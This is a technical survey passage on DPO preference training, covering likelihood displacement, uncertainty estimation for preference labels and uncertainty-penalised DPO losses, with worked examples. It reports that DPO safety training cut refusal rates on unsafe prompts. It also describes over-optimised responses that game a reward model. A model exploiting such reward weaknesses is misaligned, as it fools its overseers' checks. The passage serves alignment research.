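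The effect disappears when both responses are one token long. DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, and the π_j terms cancel, leaving +1 for the chosen token's logit and −1 for the rejected token's. This difference is the same size whether the tokens have probabilities of 0.4 or 0.0004.

The contributions of the tokens in a response add up, so a 470-token answer can have a larger gradient than a 70-token one. The longer answer also has a much lower probability, but its length causes both differences. The gradient for the network's parameters also depends on how those parameters affect the logits, which adds no factor of 1/π. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show the same limit. In their formula for how fast the chosen response's log-probability changes, the coefficients that depend on token probabilities always lie between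 −2 and 2.

The gradient for a rejected response neither explodes nor vanishes as the response becomes improbable. Only the weight σ(−ρ) slows the decline in the response's probability, and the probability it loses has to go to other responses.

### How the chosen response loses probability

DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. This happens because the tokens share the network's parameters. If training adjusted the logits of two one-token responses directly, it would raise the chosen token's logit and lower the rejected token's, which always makes the chosen token more probable.

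The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two lists. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their unembeddings have in common, and the remaining direction may point toward a third token.

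Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and each token's unembedding has two numbers: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The update direction is (−1, 1). The table shows the effect of one full step in that direction with the unembeddings held fixed.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 80% | 13% |
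| Never (rejected) | −3 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Yes | +3 | 10% | 87% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8 to 59, so the DPO loss has fallen, and the model now answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became more likely. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

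Some displacement is harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained the Llama model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". They also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement does little harm there.

In safety training, DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often, although the only aim was to make them refuse. Razin and colleagues had a Llama 3 chat model write two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better, and ran DPO on the pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For a smaller Gemma model, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model had decided which was better. Choosing the winner of these ties at random led to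 similar results. Houliston and colleagues worry about close calls like these, but the drop in refusals came from the similarity of the two responses and did not require unusually large weights.

Razin and colleagues measure how similar the chosen and rejected responses are by summing the hidden embeddings along each one. Their CHES score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the decline.

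Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. However, the filter is not a general test for ambiguity. People disagree about the necklace answers, but the answers are very different, so a filter based on similarity could easily keep them.

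Fisch and colleagues show where DPO can move probability, using a model that ignores word order and draws each word independently. Say the vocabulary has four equally probable words, the chosen response is "gold lasts longer" and the rejected one is "silver lasts longer". DPO raises the logit of "gold" and lowers that of "silver" by the same amount. A change of 1 raises the probability of the chosen response from 1.6% to 2.1%. A change of 3 lowers it to 0.2%, because the model now writes "gold gold gold" 75% of the time. Real language models are less crude, but the example shows how a growing margin can first raise the probability of the chosen response and then lower it.

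IPO would stop earlier, but at β = 0.1 it reaches its target gap of 5 after a logit change of 2.5, when the chosen response's probability has already fallen to 0.4%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that this happens because IPO controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far either one moves from the reference policy. Log-ratios of −95 and −100 meet the target gap just as well as 5 and 0. Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO.

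### Pairs on which DPO slows down too early

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raises almost the opposite objection, that on many pairs DPO stops separating the preferred response from the rejected one too soon. The margin measures improvement over the reference policy, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone.

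In an example from Yuan and colleagues, β is 1 and the reference policy's log-probability for the chosen response is 3 lower than for the rejected one. Training has narrowed this difference to 1. The margin is therefore 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.119, although the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one. They call this premature satisfaction. They found that the reference assigned the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even when they used a reference already trained with SimPO, a method designed to avoid the mismatch.

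IPO has the same weakness. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), its target is the reference policy's log-probability difference between the preferred and rejected responses, plus a fixed amount, so the ranking stays wrong when the reference favours the rejected response by more than that amount.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on these pairs and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example, the margin becomes −1 and the weight rises to 0.731. With everything else equal, a Llama 3 model trained this way gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4% of test pairs, against 55.9% for DPO. It also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. The full method, which adds a stronger reference and a required extra margin, beat DPO by 8.9 points averaged over four win rates for Llama 3 models.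 Treating the reference as neutral accounted for about 4.7 of those points.

Whether DPO stops too early depends on the goal. If 88% of people prefer the chosen response, a margin of 2 is exactly right at β = 1, and the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty still produces the rejected response more often. HyPO gives up that balance on such pairs to get the ranking right. However, ranking whole responses by log-probability nearly always puts long ones lower. With the typical values given earlier, a 470-token answer starts with a log-probability 277 below that of a 70-token one. If people chose the long answer, HyPO would keep pushing at nearly full strength until it had closed most of that gap, even though the gap reflects length more than quality. The direct comparisons are therefore better evidence for HyPO than the ranking figures.

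HyPO also makes doubtful labels more influential. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify noise when a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly. In their example, the update becomes about six times as strong, which helps if the annotator was right but does harm if the annotator misclicked or the pair was a close call. With one label per pair, the data look the same in all three cases.

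## Estimating how uncertain a preference is

A developer who wants DPO to rely less on uncertain pairs first has to identify them. A pair can be uncertain because nobody knows what people prefer or because people are known to disagree. Most estimators detect only one of these two kinds of uncertainty.

### Two test cases

Suppose 1,000 annotators judge one pair and split 500 to 500. The estimate of the preference probability p is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.016, so p almost certainly lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The pair is as ambiguous as it can be, but there is almost no estimation uncertainty. A second pair has a single label. If every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, the 95% range for p after seeing that label is 0.16 to 0.99, so people might be nearly unanimous about this pair or evenly divided.

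Statisticians call estimation uncertainty epistemic and inherent ambiguity aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives a standard formula for separating them. If the next label counts as 1 when it favours response A and 0 otherwise, then

variance of the next label = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

The variance and average on the right are over the values of p that remain plausible. The first term is estimation uncertainty and the second is inherent ambiguity.

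| Pair | Variance of the next label | Estimation uncertainty | Inherent ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 labels each way | 0.250 | 0.0002 | 0.250 |
| One label | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.167 |

The next vote is about equally hard to predict for both pairs, so unpredictability alone does not distinguish them. A reward model's predicted probability has the same problem, because 0.5 can mean either that people are split or that the model has not learned which response they prefer. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which is about models that check individual reasoning steps, therefore uses the predicted probability to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement among several models to measure epistemic uncertainty. It found the two measures complementary.

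The next table shows how the common estimators respond to the two test pairs.

| Estimator | 500 of 1,000 labels each way | One label |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among reward models | Low | High only if the models have not all fitted the label |
| Spread of a Bayesian reward model | Low | High, unless the data contain many similar pairs |
| Repeated labels | Give p precisely | Give nothing until more people vote |
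| Stated preference strength | Separates close calls from strong opposing views | Records how one person felt |
| Distributional reward model | Wide spread if opposing views are strong | A guess from similar pairs |
| Entropy of the model's responses | Unrelated to the votes | Unrelated to the vote |

### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained on different data or from different random starts. Its members should give similar scores where the data settle the answer and different scores where they do not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. Only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples differed. One of their methods scores a response by

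mean of the five rewards − λ × variance of the five rewards

If the five models give a response rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. At λ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the response scores 0. A response that all five models rate at 1.5 has zero variance, so it scores 1.5 and ranks higher despite its lower mean.

In these experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled preferences in place of people, and the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and picked the one with the highest score. With the flipped labels, ensembles improved the true reward of the chosen response by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Picking by the mean score of the five models still led to over-optimization, but subtracting the variance prevented it, so the disagreement among the models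 was useful information. However, flipping a random quarter of the labels makes every pair equally ambiguous, so the experiment could not show whether an ensemble distinguishes pairs on which people are divided from pairs whose preferences are poorly known.

On the evenly split test pair, each model trains on 1,000 labels that balance out and learns a reward gap near zero, so the models agree. On the one-label pair, five flexible models trained on the same label can all fit it confidently, so they can agree despite having little evidence. This matters more for DPO than for the experiments by Coste and colleagues, because DPO's loss uses the training pairs themselves, while those experiments scored new responses. The bootstrap, which draws each model's training set at random with replacement, is a partial remedy. About 37% of the models then never train on a given pair, so their scores for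 it are real predictions. However, each model learns from fewer distinct examples.

The models in an ensemble can also assign different rewards while agreeing on the preference, so differences in their rewards don't always indicate uncertainty. Comparisons fix only the gap between rewards, so one model might give the two necklace answers 1.4 and 0.6 while another gives them 11.4 and 10.6. The gap is 0.8 in both models, but their scores for each answer differ by 10. *RewardUQ* prevents this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps rewards centred near zero, a step that practitioners often overlook, according to the paper.

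Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it, often with less than 1% as many parameters. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that the members were too alike. They stacked the members' matrices and added a term to the loss that rewards a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. Identical members add nothing new to the stack, so the term pushes members apart. But the term acts on the parameters and doesn't account for how many labels a pair has, so it can increase disagreement without focusing it on the pairs whose preferences are uncertain. Houliston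 and colleagues later based their DPO penalty on an ensemble of five GPT-2 models.

### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian method estimates how far one model's parameters could move and still fit the data, so it doesn't require training several models. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to a trained reward model. The approximation measures how sharply the loss rises when each parameter changes. A sharp rise means that only a narrow range of values fits the data well, while a flat loss means that many values would do almost as well. This gives a normal distribution over the parameters, and so over the reward of any response.

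The calculation is simplest for a model that freezes the language model and trains only a linear output layer. Each response then has a fixed list of features z, and the standard deviation of its reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H adds up, over all training pairs, w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, and then adds λ times the identity matrix. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, λ is the strength of the prior assumption that parameters are small, and w is the slope of the sigmoid at the predicted reward gap. Each comparison thus reduces the uncertainty about responses that differ in the same way.

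Suppose each test pair depends on one feature that no other pair shares, and λ = 1. For the evenly split pair, w is 0.25, H is 1,000 × 0.25 + 1 = 251, and the standard deviation of the reward gap is 0.06. For the one-label pair, the best-fitting gap is 0.40, H is 1.24, and the standard deviation is 0.90. The method therefore correctly gives low uncertainty for the evenly split pair and high uncertainty for the one-label pair, and the prior keeps the gap finite even with a single label.

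Real pairs share features, so the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends on whether the features capture what people care about. If the frozen model gives two quite different answers nearly the same features, labels for one will wrongly reduce the uncertainty about the other. Some implementations set every w to 1 to save computation. H then depends only on which responses annotators compared, not on which they preferred, so the estimate measures how well the data cover a type of comparison and contains no information about disagreement.

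Yang and colleagues wanted uncertainty to rise for responses unlike the training data. In one example, an over-optimised response that repeats "quality and quality" and "ensure compliance" scores 7.1 on the trained reward model but −0.9 on the larger model that stood in for human judgement. When they used an ordinary reward model to pick the best of many responses, the larger model's score eventually fell. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty reduced this decline. All their labels came from the one larger model, so this experiment did not involve disagreement between people either.

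Later work applies the same idea to more specific problems. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds a Laplace approximation to an output layer of about 512 parameters and uses the uncertainty to choose which pairs people should label next. Estimation uncertainty is the right basis for this choice because a 1,001st label on the evenly split pair would be wasted. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as unknown and updates its distribution from a few demonstrations in the model's input.

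### How well calibrated these models are

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is roughly right, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes this a precondition for penalising variance. The usual check is calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives responses a 70% probability of being preferred, they should win 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probability and actual success rate across groups of pairs with similar predictions, weighted by group size. A group with an average prediction of 75% and a success rate of 65% has a gap of 0.10.

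*RewardUQ* compared four methods on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after training on each of three preference datasets:

- an ensemble of 20 small output networks that share one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- a Bayesian linear output layer
- a DPO model that computes each implicit reward 20 times, with different random parts of its last hidden layer switched off

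Calibration error was mostly below 0.10 for all the methods. The researchers had chosen each method's settings partly for low calibration error on separate data, which should have helped. Exceptions included the ensemble of small networks, whose confidence limits became much less reliable on a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model.

No method was consistently best once the researchers also counted how often a model was confidently right or confidently wrong. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer and the small networks did much better on top of a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than on a general-purpose model. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so their ensembles may have performed worse than they could have.

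Low calibration error is weak evidence that a model estimates uncertainty well. The test set contains every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicts 50% has an error of zero. The separate check on confidence limits penalises limits that are too narrow but never ones that are too wide, so a range of 0% to 100% would also pass. Neither check distinguishes pairs the model knows too little about from pairs on which people disagree. *RewardUQ* also did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models after DPO or reinforcement learning.

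### Repeated labels and stated strength

Asking more people measures p directly, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. At p = 0.5, four labels give a standard error of 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 labels per pair, or more than a million judgements for MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. Even then, anonymous labels would not show whether a split came from individual people wavering or from people with opposed tastes.

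The labels also need a suitable statistical model. Xu and Jurgens describe a tradition, started by Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, of models that assume each item has one hidden correct answer and estimate each annotator's error rate. Under that assumption, a 500–500 split is evidence that the annotators are unreliable. Newer models predict each annotator's vote or the whole distribution of votes. For annotators with few labels, they can also use information from the rest of the population, which is called partial pooling.

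Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response helps explain a split vote. The evenly split pair is a close call if all 1,000 annotators report a slight preference, but it divides people with firm views if they all report a significant one. In MultiPref, 11% of pairs have significant preferences on both sides, as do 15% in HelpSteer2. For the one-label pair, strength is the only available clue, but it is a weak one because a person can be certain of a taste that half the population does not share. People also use rating scales differently, and Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that finer scales produce more variable ratings than two-way choices.

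DPO discards information about how uncertain a preference is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that the Bradley-Terry loss reduces preference probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 to the same label. It suggests asking AI judges for a confidence score and training the reward model with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and its target.

An AI judge's stated confidence may not be very useful, however. In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the labelling model rate its confidence in each preference and used these ratings to weight the DPO loss. The resulting model summarised posts worse than one trained with ordinary DPO. This was a single test with one model and one dataset, but it is a reason to check such scores against human votes before relying on them.

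### Distributional reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict disagreement from the text alone, so that developers would not need several labels for every new pair. Their main model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that represents how much people's opinions of it vary. The difference between the rewards of A and B is then also normally distributed, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

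σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

In this formula, ρ is a correlation and is unrelated to the implicit margin. It accounts for people judging similar responses similarly. The researchers set it from the share of annotators who declared a tie.

The model turns this distribution into predicted vote shares. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a larger one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a significant preference. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the annotators' actual votes. The table shows the predictions for two pairs whose responses have equal mean rewards.

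| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

An ordinary reward model would predict 50% for both pairs. The distributional model separates the first, a close call, from the second, where people disagree. The researchers flag disagreement when the distance between the two means, minus a multiple of σ_A + σ_B, is low.

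They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts how annotators will distribute their scores from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive when the product of the probabilities of a 1 and a 5 is high. Both models used every annotator's label. They tested how well the models distinguished pairs with significant opposing preferences from pairs on which annotators agreed. They again measured this by AUROC, the chance of putting one random pair of each kind in the right order (0.5 for guessing).

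On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model scored 0.615, against 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. On HelpSteer2, the classifier scored 0.648, against 0.489 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on all votes. Both differences are close to the gain of 0.16 that Zhang and colleagues report. The mean-and-variance model did this without becoming worse at predicting which response people preferred. An earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and preference strength, scored 0.549 on MultiPref and predicted the preferred response only 53% of the time.

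The gain of 0.16 overstates the improvement because the ordinary models did worse than guessing. Compared with guessing, the improvement is 0.115 on MultiPref and 0.148 on HelpSteer2, and with an AUROC of 0.615, the model still puts 38.5% of comparisons in the wrong order. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA scored 0.400 on MultiPref when small reward gaps were treated as signs of disagreement. Treating large gaps as signs of disagreement instead would have scored 0.600, almost as high as the distributional model. A developer would have to know in advance to reverse the rule, but the result suggests that annotators often disagree about responses that are noticeably different.

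Zhang and colleagues also used the classifier to search WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for divisive prompts. Of the 50 it ranked highest, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply, and 8 were underspecified. They did not report how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark.

A distributional model is meant to measure inherent ambiguity, so it can identify the evenly split pair. For the one-label pair, it predicts a spread of opinion from similar pairs but does not indicate how much evidence supports that prediction. An ensemble of distributional models could estimate both the ambiguity and the strength of the evidence, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* mentions earlier work that combines probabilistic outputs with ensembles in this way.

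### The entropy of the model's own responses

Some methods need no votes. They sample several responses to a prompt and compute the entropy, −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of samples that give a particular answer. With ten samples, the entropy is 0 if they all agree and 2.3 if they all differ. High entropy can indicate that a model is guessing at a fact.

The entropy of a model's answers is a poor guide to preferences. A model asked for a poem may write ten different ones even if every reader would agree on which of two is better. A model that always answers the necklace question with the same long list has zero entropy, although readers may be evenly split over the list. Entropy is also calculated for each prompt rather than each pair, so it stays the same whether a pair has one label or 1,000.

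### Conformal Feedback Alignment

Chen and colleagues use entropy as one ingredient of a score for individual answers. They argue that a comparison is only as trustworthy as the two answers in it, and that earlier methods looked only at the reliability of the label. Their method, Conformal Feedback Alignment (CFA), gives each answer y a nonconformity score:

s = −(frequency of y) + λ₁ × (entropy of the samples) − λ₂ × (similarity of y to the most frequent answer)

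An answer gets a low score if the model often repeats it or if it resembles the model's usual answer. The researchers sampled at a low temperature so that answers would recur. If the model's token probabilities are available, the score is −ln π(y|x).

The next step is conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of answers with a known success rate. The researchers score 100 calibration examples with known outputs and choose a threshold so that the set of answers below it contains a correct one with, for example, 80% probability. CFA uses two such sets, with 80% and 50% coverage. Each set has a confidence value. A pair gets the weight u of the set that contains both its responses, or the average of the two values if the responses belong to different sets. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, a mixed pair would have a weight of 0.65. The DPO loss becomes

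L = −u ln σ(ρ)

where ρ is again the implicit margin. At the same margin, a pair with a weight of 0.8 produces an update 1.6 times as large as one with a weight of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested CFA with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the answers out of 100. CFA beat ordinary DPO in all nine combinations, by 0.49 to 1.62 points. The largest gain was on summarisation with Llama 2, where DPO scored 65.7 and CFA scored 67.3. Ordinary DPO had scored 1.8 points higher than supervised fine-tuning there, so CFA nearly doubled the benefit of preference training. In direct comparisons on summarisation, GPT-4o chose the CFA models' answers 56% to 64% of the time. CFA also beat weighting the loss by entropy or by the labelling model's confidence.

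These gains are consistent but small, and GPT-4 helped supply the preference labels, so closely related models provided both the training signal and the evaluation. With only 100 calibration examples, the true coverage of an 80% set typically misses its target by about four percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that a small calibration set can make the reliability estimates inaccurate.

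The reasoning behind the weights is also questionable. Chen and colleagues treat a set with higher coverage as more reliable. But for a given prompt, the 80% set contains everything in the 50% set plus some less typical answers. Its larger size makes it more likely to include a correct answer, but doesn't make each answer in it more trustworthy.

CFA cannot distinguish the two test cases, because its weight depends only on the responses and would be the same after one label as after 1,000. Two typical, well-written answers would get their sets' weight even if readers were evenly split between them. The weight also doesn't limit over-confidence, because the scaled loss still has no minimum with a single label.

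## Uncertainty-penalised DPO

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program on a fixed record of past actions, so the program cannot test untried actions. Researchers in that field often subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimated reward and maximise the result. Houliston and colleagues applied this form of pessimism to DPO in 2024. In their NeurIPS workshop abstract, *Uncertainty-Penalized Directed Preference Optimization*, they wrote that the penalty is meant to "dampen gradient updates for uncertain samples".

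Uncertainty-penalised DPO needs a number u for every response, the standard deviation of its reward. The experiment estimated u from the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, which mainly reflects estimation uncertainty and is a poor measure of divided opinion. It tested three penalties based on u. The additive penalty has no effect when the two responses are equally uncertain, and the multiplicative penalty makes early updates larger. Only the summed penalty weakens the update on every uncertain pair, but it did worse than ordinary DPO on the most uncertain prompts in the experiment.

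### Subtracting the uncertainty

The additive penalty replaces the reward in RLHF's objective with a conservative estimate:

maximise: average of (r(x, y) − u(y|x)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The derivation of DPO then goes through almost unchanged. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^((r − u)/β) and rescales, and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + u(y|x) + β ln Z(x)

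Annotators choose by the actual reward r, not by the conservative estimate, so r is what goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z(x) cancels as usual, and the loss for a pair is

L = −ln σ(ρ + u(chosen) − u(rejected))

This is the DPO loss with an offset Δ = u(chosen) − u(rejected) added to the implicit margin. The direction of the update stays the same, and its weight changes from σ(−ρ) to σ(−ρ − Δ).

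Suppose the necklace answers have rewards of 1.4 and 0.6, as before, and uncertainties of 1.0 for the long answer and 0.2 for the short one. Both conservative estimates are 0.4, so the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two answers. The loss produces this result by weighting the labels unequally. At the start of training, a label for the long answer has an offset of 0.8 and a weight of 0.31, while a label for the short answer has an offset of −0.8 and a weight of 0.69. Since 69% of labels favour the long answer, the two sets of labels have the same total weight (0.69 × 0.31 = 0.31 × 0.69). Their opposing effects cancel, so the policy doesn't change.

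This penalty is pessimistic about responses, which is different from doubting labels. It weakens the update when the chosen response is the more uncertain one and strengthens it when the rejected response is. Houliston and colleagues want both effects, since an uncertain rejected response should become even less probable, but they acknowledge that the two uncertainties can cancel. If both necklace answers had an uncertainty of 1.0, the offset would be zero and the pair would get the full DPO update, even though the reward estimates for both answers would be very uncertain.

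The cancellation follows from the Bradley-Terry model, in which adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the preference probability. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates uncertainty only for relative rewards. An uncertainty that depends only on the prompt would cancel in the additive loss, however large it was.

The offset also does not limit over-confidence about a single label, because it only shifts the DPO loss curve sideways and the loss still has no minimum. If gradient descent could adjust the margin directly, an offset of 0.8 would eventually leave the margin about 0.8 below DPO's, and training 2.2 times as long (e^0.8) would make up the difference.

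The sign of the offset also matters. In the derivation by Houliston and colleagues, the policy represents only the conservative part of the reward, so the loss has to add the uncertainty back to predict people's choices. *TUR-DPO* (2026) also defines a reward that subtracts λ times an uncertainty, but it adds the difference between the two responses' rewards directly to the margin. The uncertainties therefore enter with the opposite sign, and an uncertain chosen response gets a larger update. *TUR-DPO* also multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, which may counteract this effect.

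### Shrinking the reward

Houliston and colleagues designed their main method, energy factor penalization, to stop the uncertainties from cancelling. It multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as uncertainty rises:

maximise: average of r(x, y) · e^(−u(y|x)/τ) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The temperature τ controls the strength of the penalty, and a lower τ means a stronger one. It is convenient to write a(y) = e^(u(y|x)/τ), which equals 1 for a response with no uncertainty and exceeds 1 otherwise. The objective then divides each reward by a(y), and the best policy is

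π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/(a(y)β)) / Z(x)

The paper's equation 32 misprints this formula with the additive exponent, (r − u)/β. The line after it and the paper's definition of Z(x) both agree with the version given here. Solving for r, and leaving out Z(x) for the moment, gives the loss

L = −ln σ(a(chosen) · r̂(chosen) − a(rejected) · r̂(rejected))

where r̂ is the implicit reward.

If both responses have the same factor a, the expression inside the sigmoid is aρ, the same as in ordinary DPO with β increased to aβ. When many annotators label the pair and a share p favour one response, the best margin is logit(p)/a. At a = 1.3, the margin is 0.31 instead of 0.405 for a 60–40 split, and 1.07 instead of 1.39 for an 80–20 split. The fully trained model is therefore less confident about an uncertain pair but still follows the majority.

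### Adding the two uncertainties

The summed penalty, which Houliston and colleagues call "addition absolute", uses the loss

L = −ln σ(ρ + u(chosen) + u(rejected))

Houliston and colleagues adapted their uncertainty penalty from the softmax-margin loss, which Kevin Gimpel and Noah Smith introduced in 2010, rather than deriving it from a penalised reward. The softmax-margin loss subtracts a cost inside the sigmoid so that training concentrates on high-cost mistakes. Houliston and colleagues reversed the sign to steer training away from uncertain pairs.

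They justify the sum as the uncertainty of the difference between the two rewards, but standard deviations don't generally add this way. If the errors in the two rewards are independent, uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.3 combine to √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, not 0.6. The sum is the largest the combined uncertainty can be, and it is correct only if the errors are perfectly negatively correlated.

The summed offset always favours whichever response won, so opposing labels on the same pair partly counteract each other. With a 60–40 split and a sum of 0.6, the best margin is 0.31. However large the sum, the best margin never falls below half of DPO's, and for this split that limit is 0.20.

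Houliston and colleagues also propose an offset equal to the probability, according to the reward models, that the rejected response is really the better one:

Φ((mean reward of rejected − mean reward of chosen) / √(u(chosen)² + u(rejected)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This offset comes closest to the stated purpose because it is near 1 for a pair that is probably mislabelled, 0.5 for a pair with equal mean rewards and near 0 for a label that the reward models' scores strongly support. Without further scaling, however, it only slightly reduces the weight of a bad label. If an annotator misclicks and the policy ranks the pair correctly, with ρ = −2, an offset of 1 reduces the weight only from 0.881 to 0.731. Houliston and colleagues report no results for this version.

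Another idea, left to future work, is to use the entropy of the policy's own responses, which would remove the need for a reward model. The printed formula for estimating this entropy lacks a minus sign, so as written its value would be highest when the policy was most certain.

### The size of the updates

The table gives the size of each update, without the common factor β, for a pair whose responses both have an uncertainty of 0.3. The multiplicative column uses τ = 1.14, which makes a = 1.3. The additive penalty's offset is zero here, so its updates are the same as DPO's.

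| Margin ρ | DPO and additive | Multiplicative | Summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.210 | 0.802 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 1.022 | 0.599 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

The multiplicative penalty makes the first update 1.3 times as large as DPO's. The slope of its loss is a · σ(−aρ), which at a margin of zero is a times DPO's slope. On a pair that the policy ranks against the label, the update is up to 1.4 times as large. It becomes smaller than DPO's only above a margin of about 1.1, where the policy's implicit rewards already imply that 75% of people would agree with the label. If gradient descent could adjust the margin directly, the pair's margin would be larger with the penalty than under DPO until both reached about 1.75.

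Multiplying ρ by 1.3 compresses the loss curve horizontally, so it falls more steeply around zero and flattens out sooner. This causes both the larger first step and the lower final margin. The claim that the penalty weakens updates on uncertain pairs therefore holds late in training but not early on. It is also false for mislabelled pairs on which the policy disagrees with the label, the case that most worried Houliston and colleagues.

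When the two responses have different uncertainties, each one's part of the gradient is multiplied by its own factor. At the start of training, an uncertain chosen response gets a stronger upward push than under DPO, and an uncertain rejected response gets a stronger downward push. No factor is below 1, so neither push can be weaker than DPO's at that point.

The larger gradients may not speed up training overall, because optimisers such as Adam scale each step according to the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a uniform increase. But the uncertain pairs, which have higher factors, would still account for a larger share of the early updates.

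The summed penalty weakens the update at every margin, but it has the least effect where a bad label would do the most harm. It removes 42% of the update at a margin of 2 and only 9% at a margin of −2.

### The missing partition function

In ordinary DPO, β ln Z(x) cancels between the two responses. Under the multiplicative penalty, each response's factor also multiplies this term, which leaves

(a(chosen) − a(rejected)) · β ln Z(x)

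inside the sigmoid. It vanishes if the two responses are equally uncertain or if Z(x) is exactly 1.

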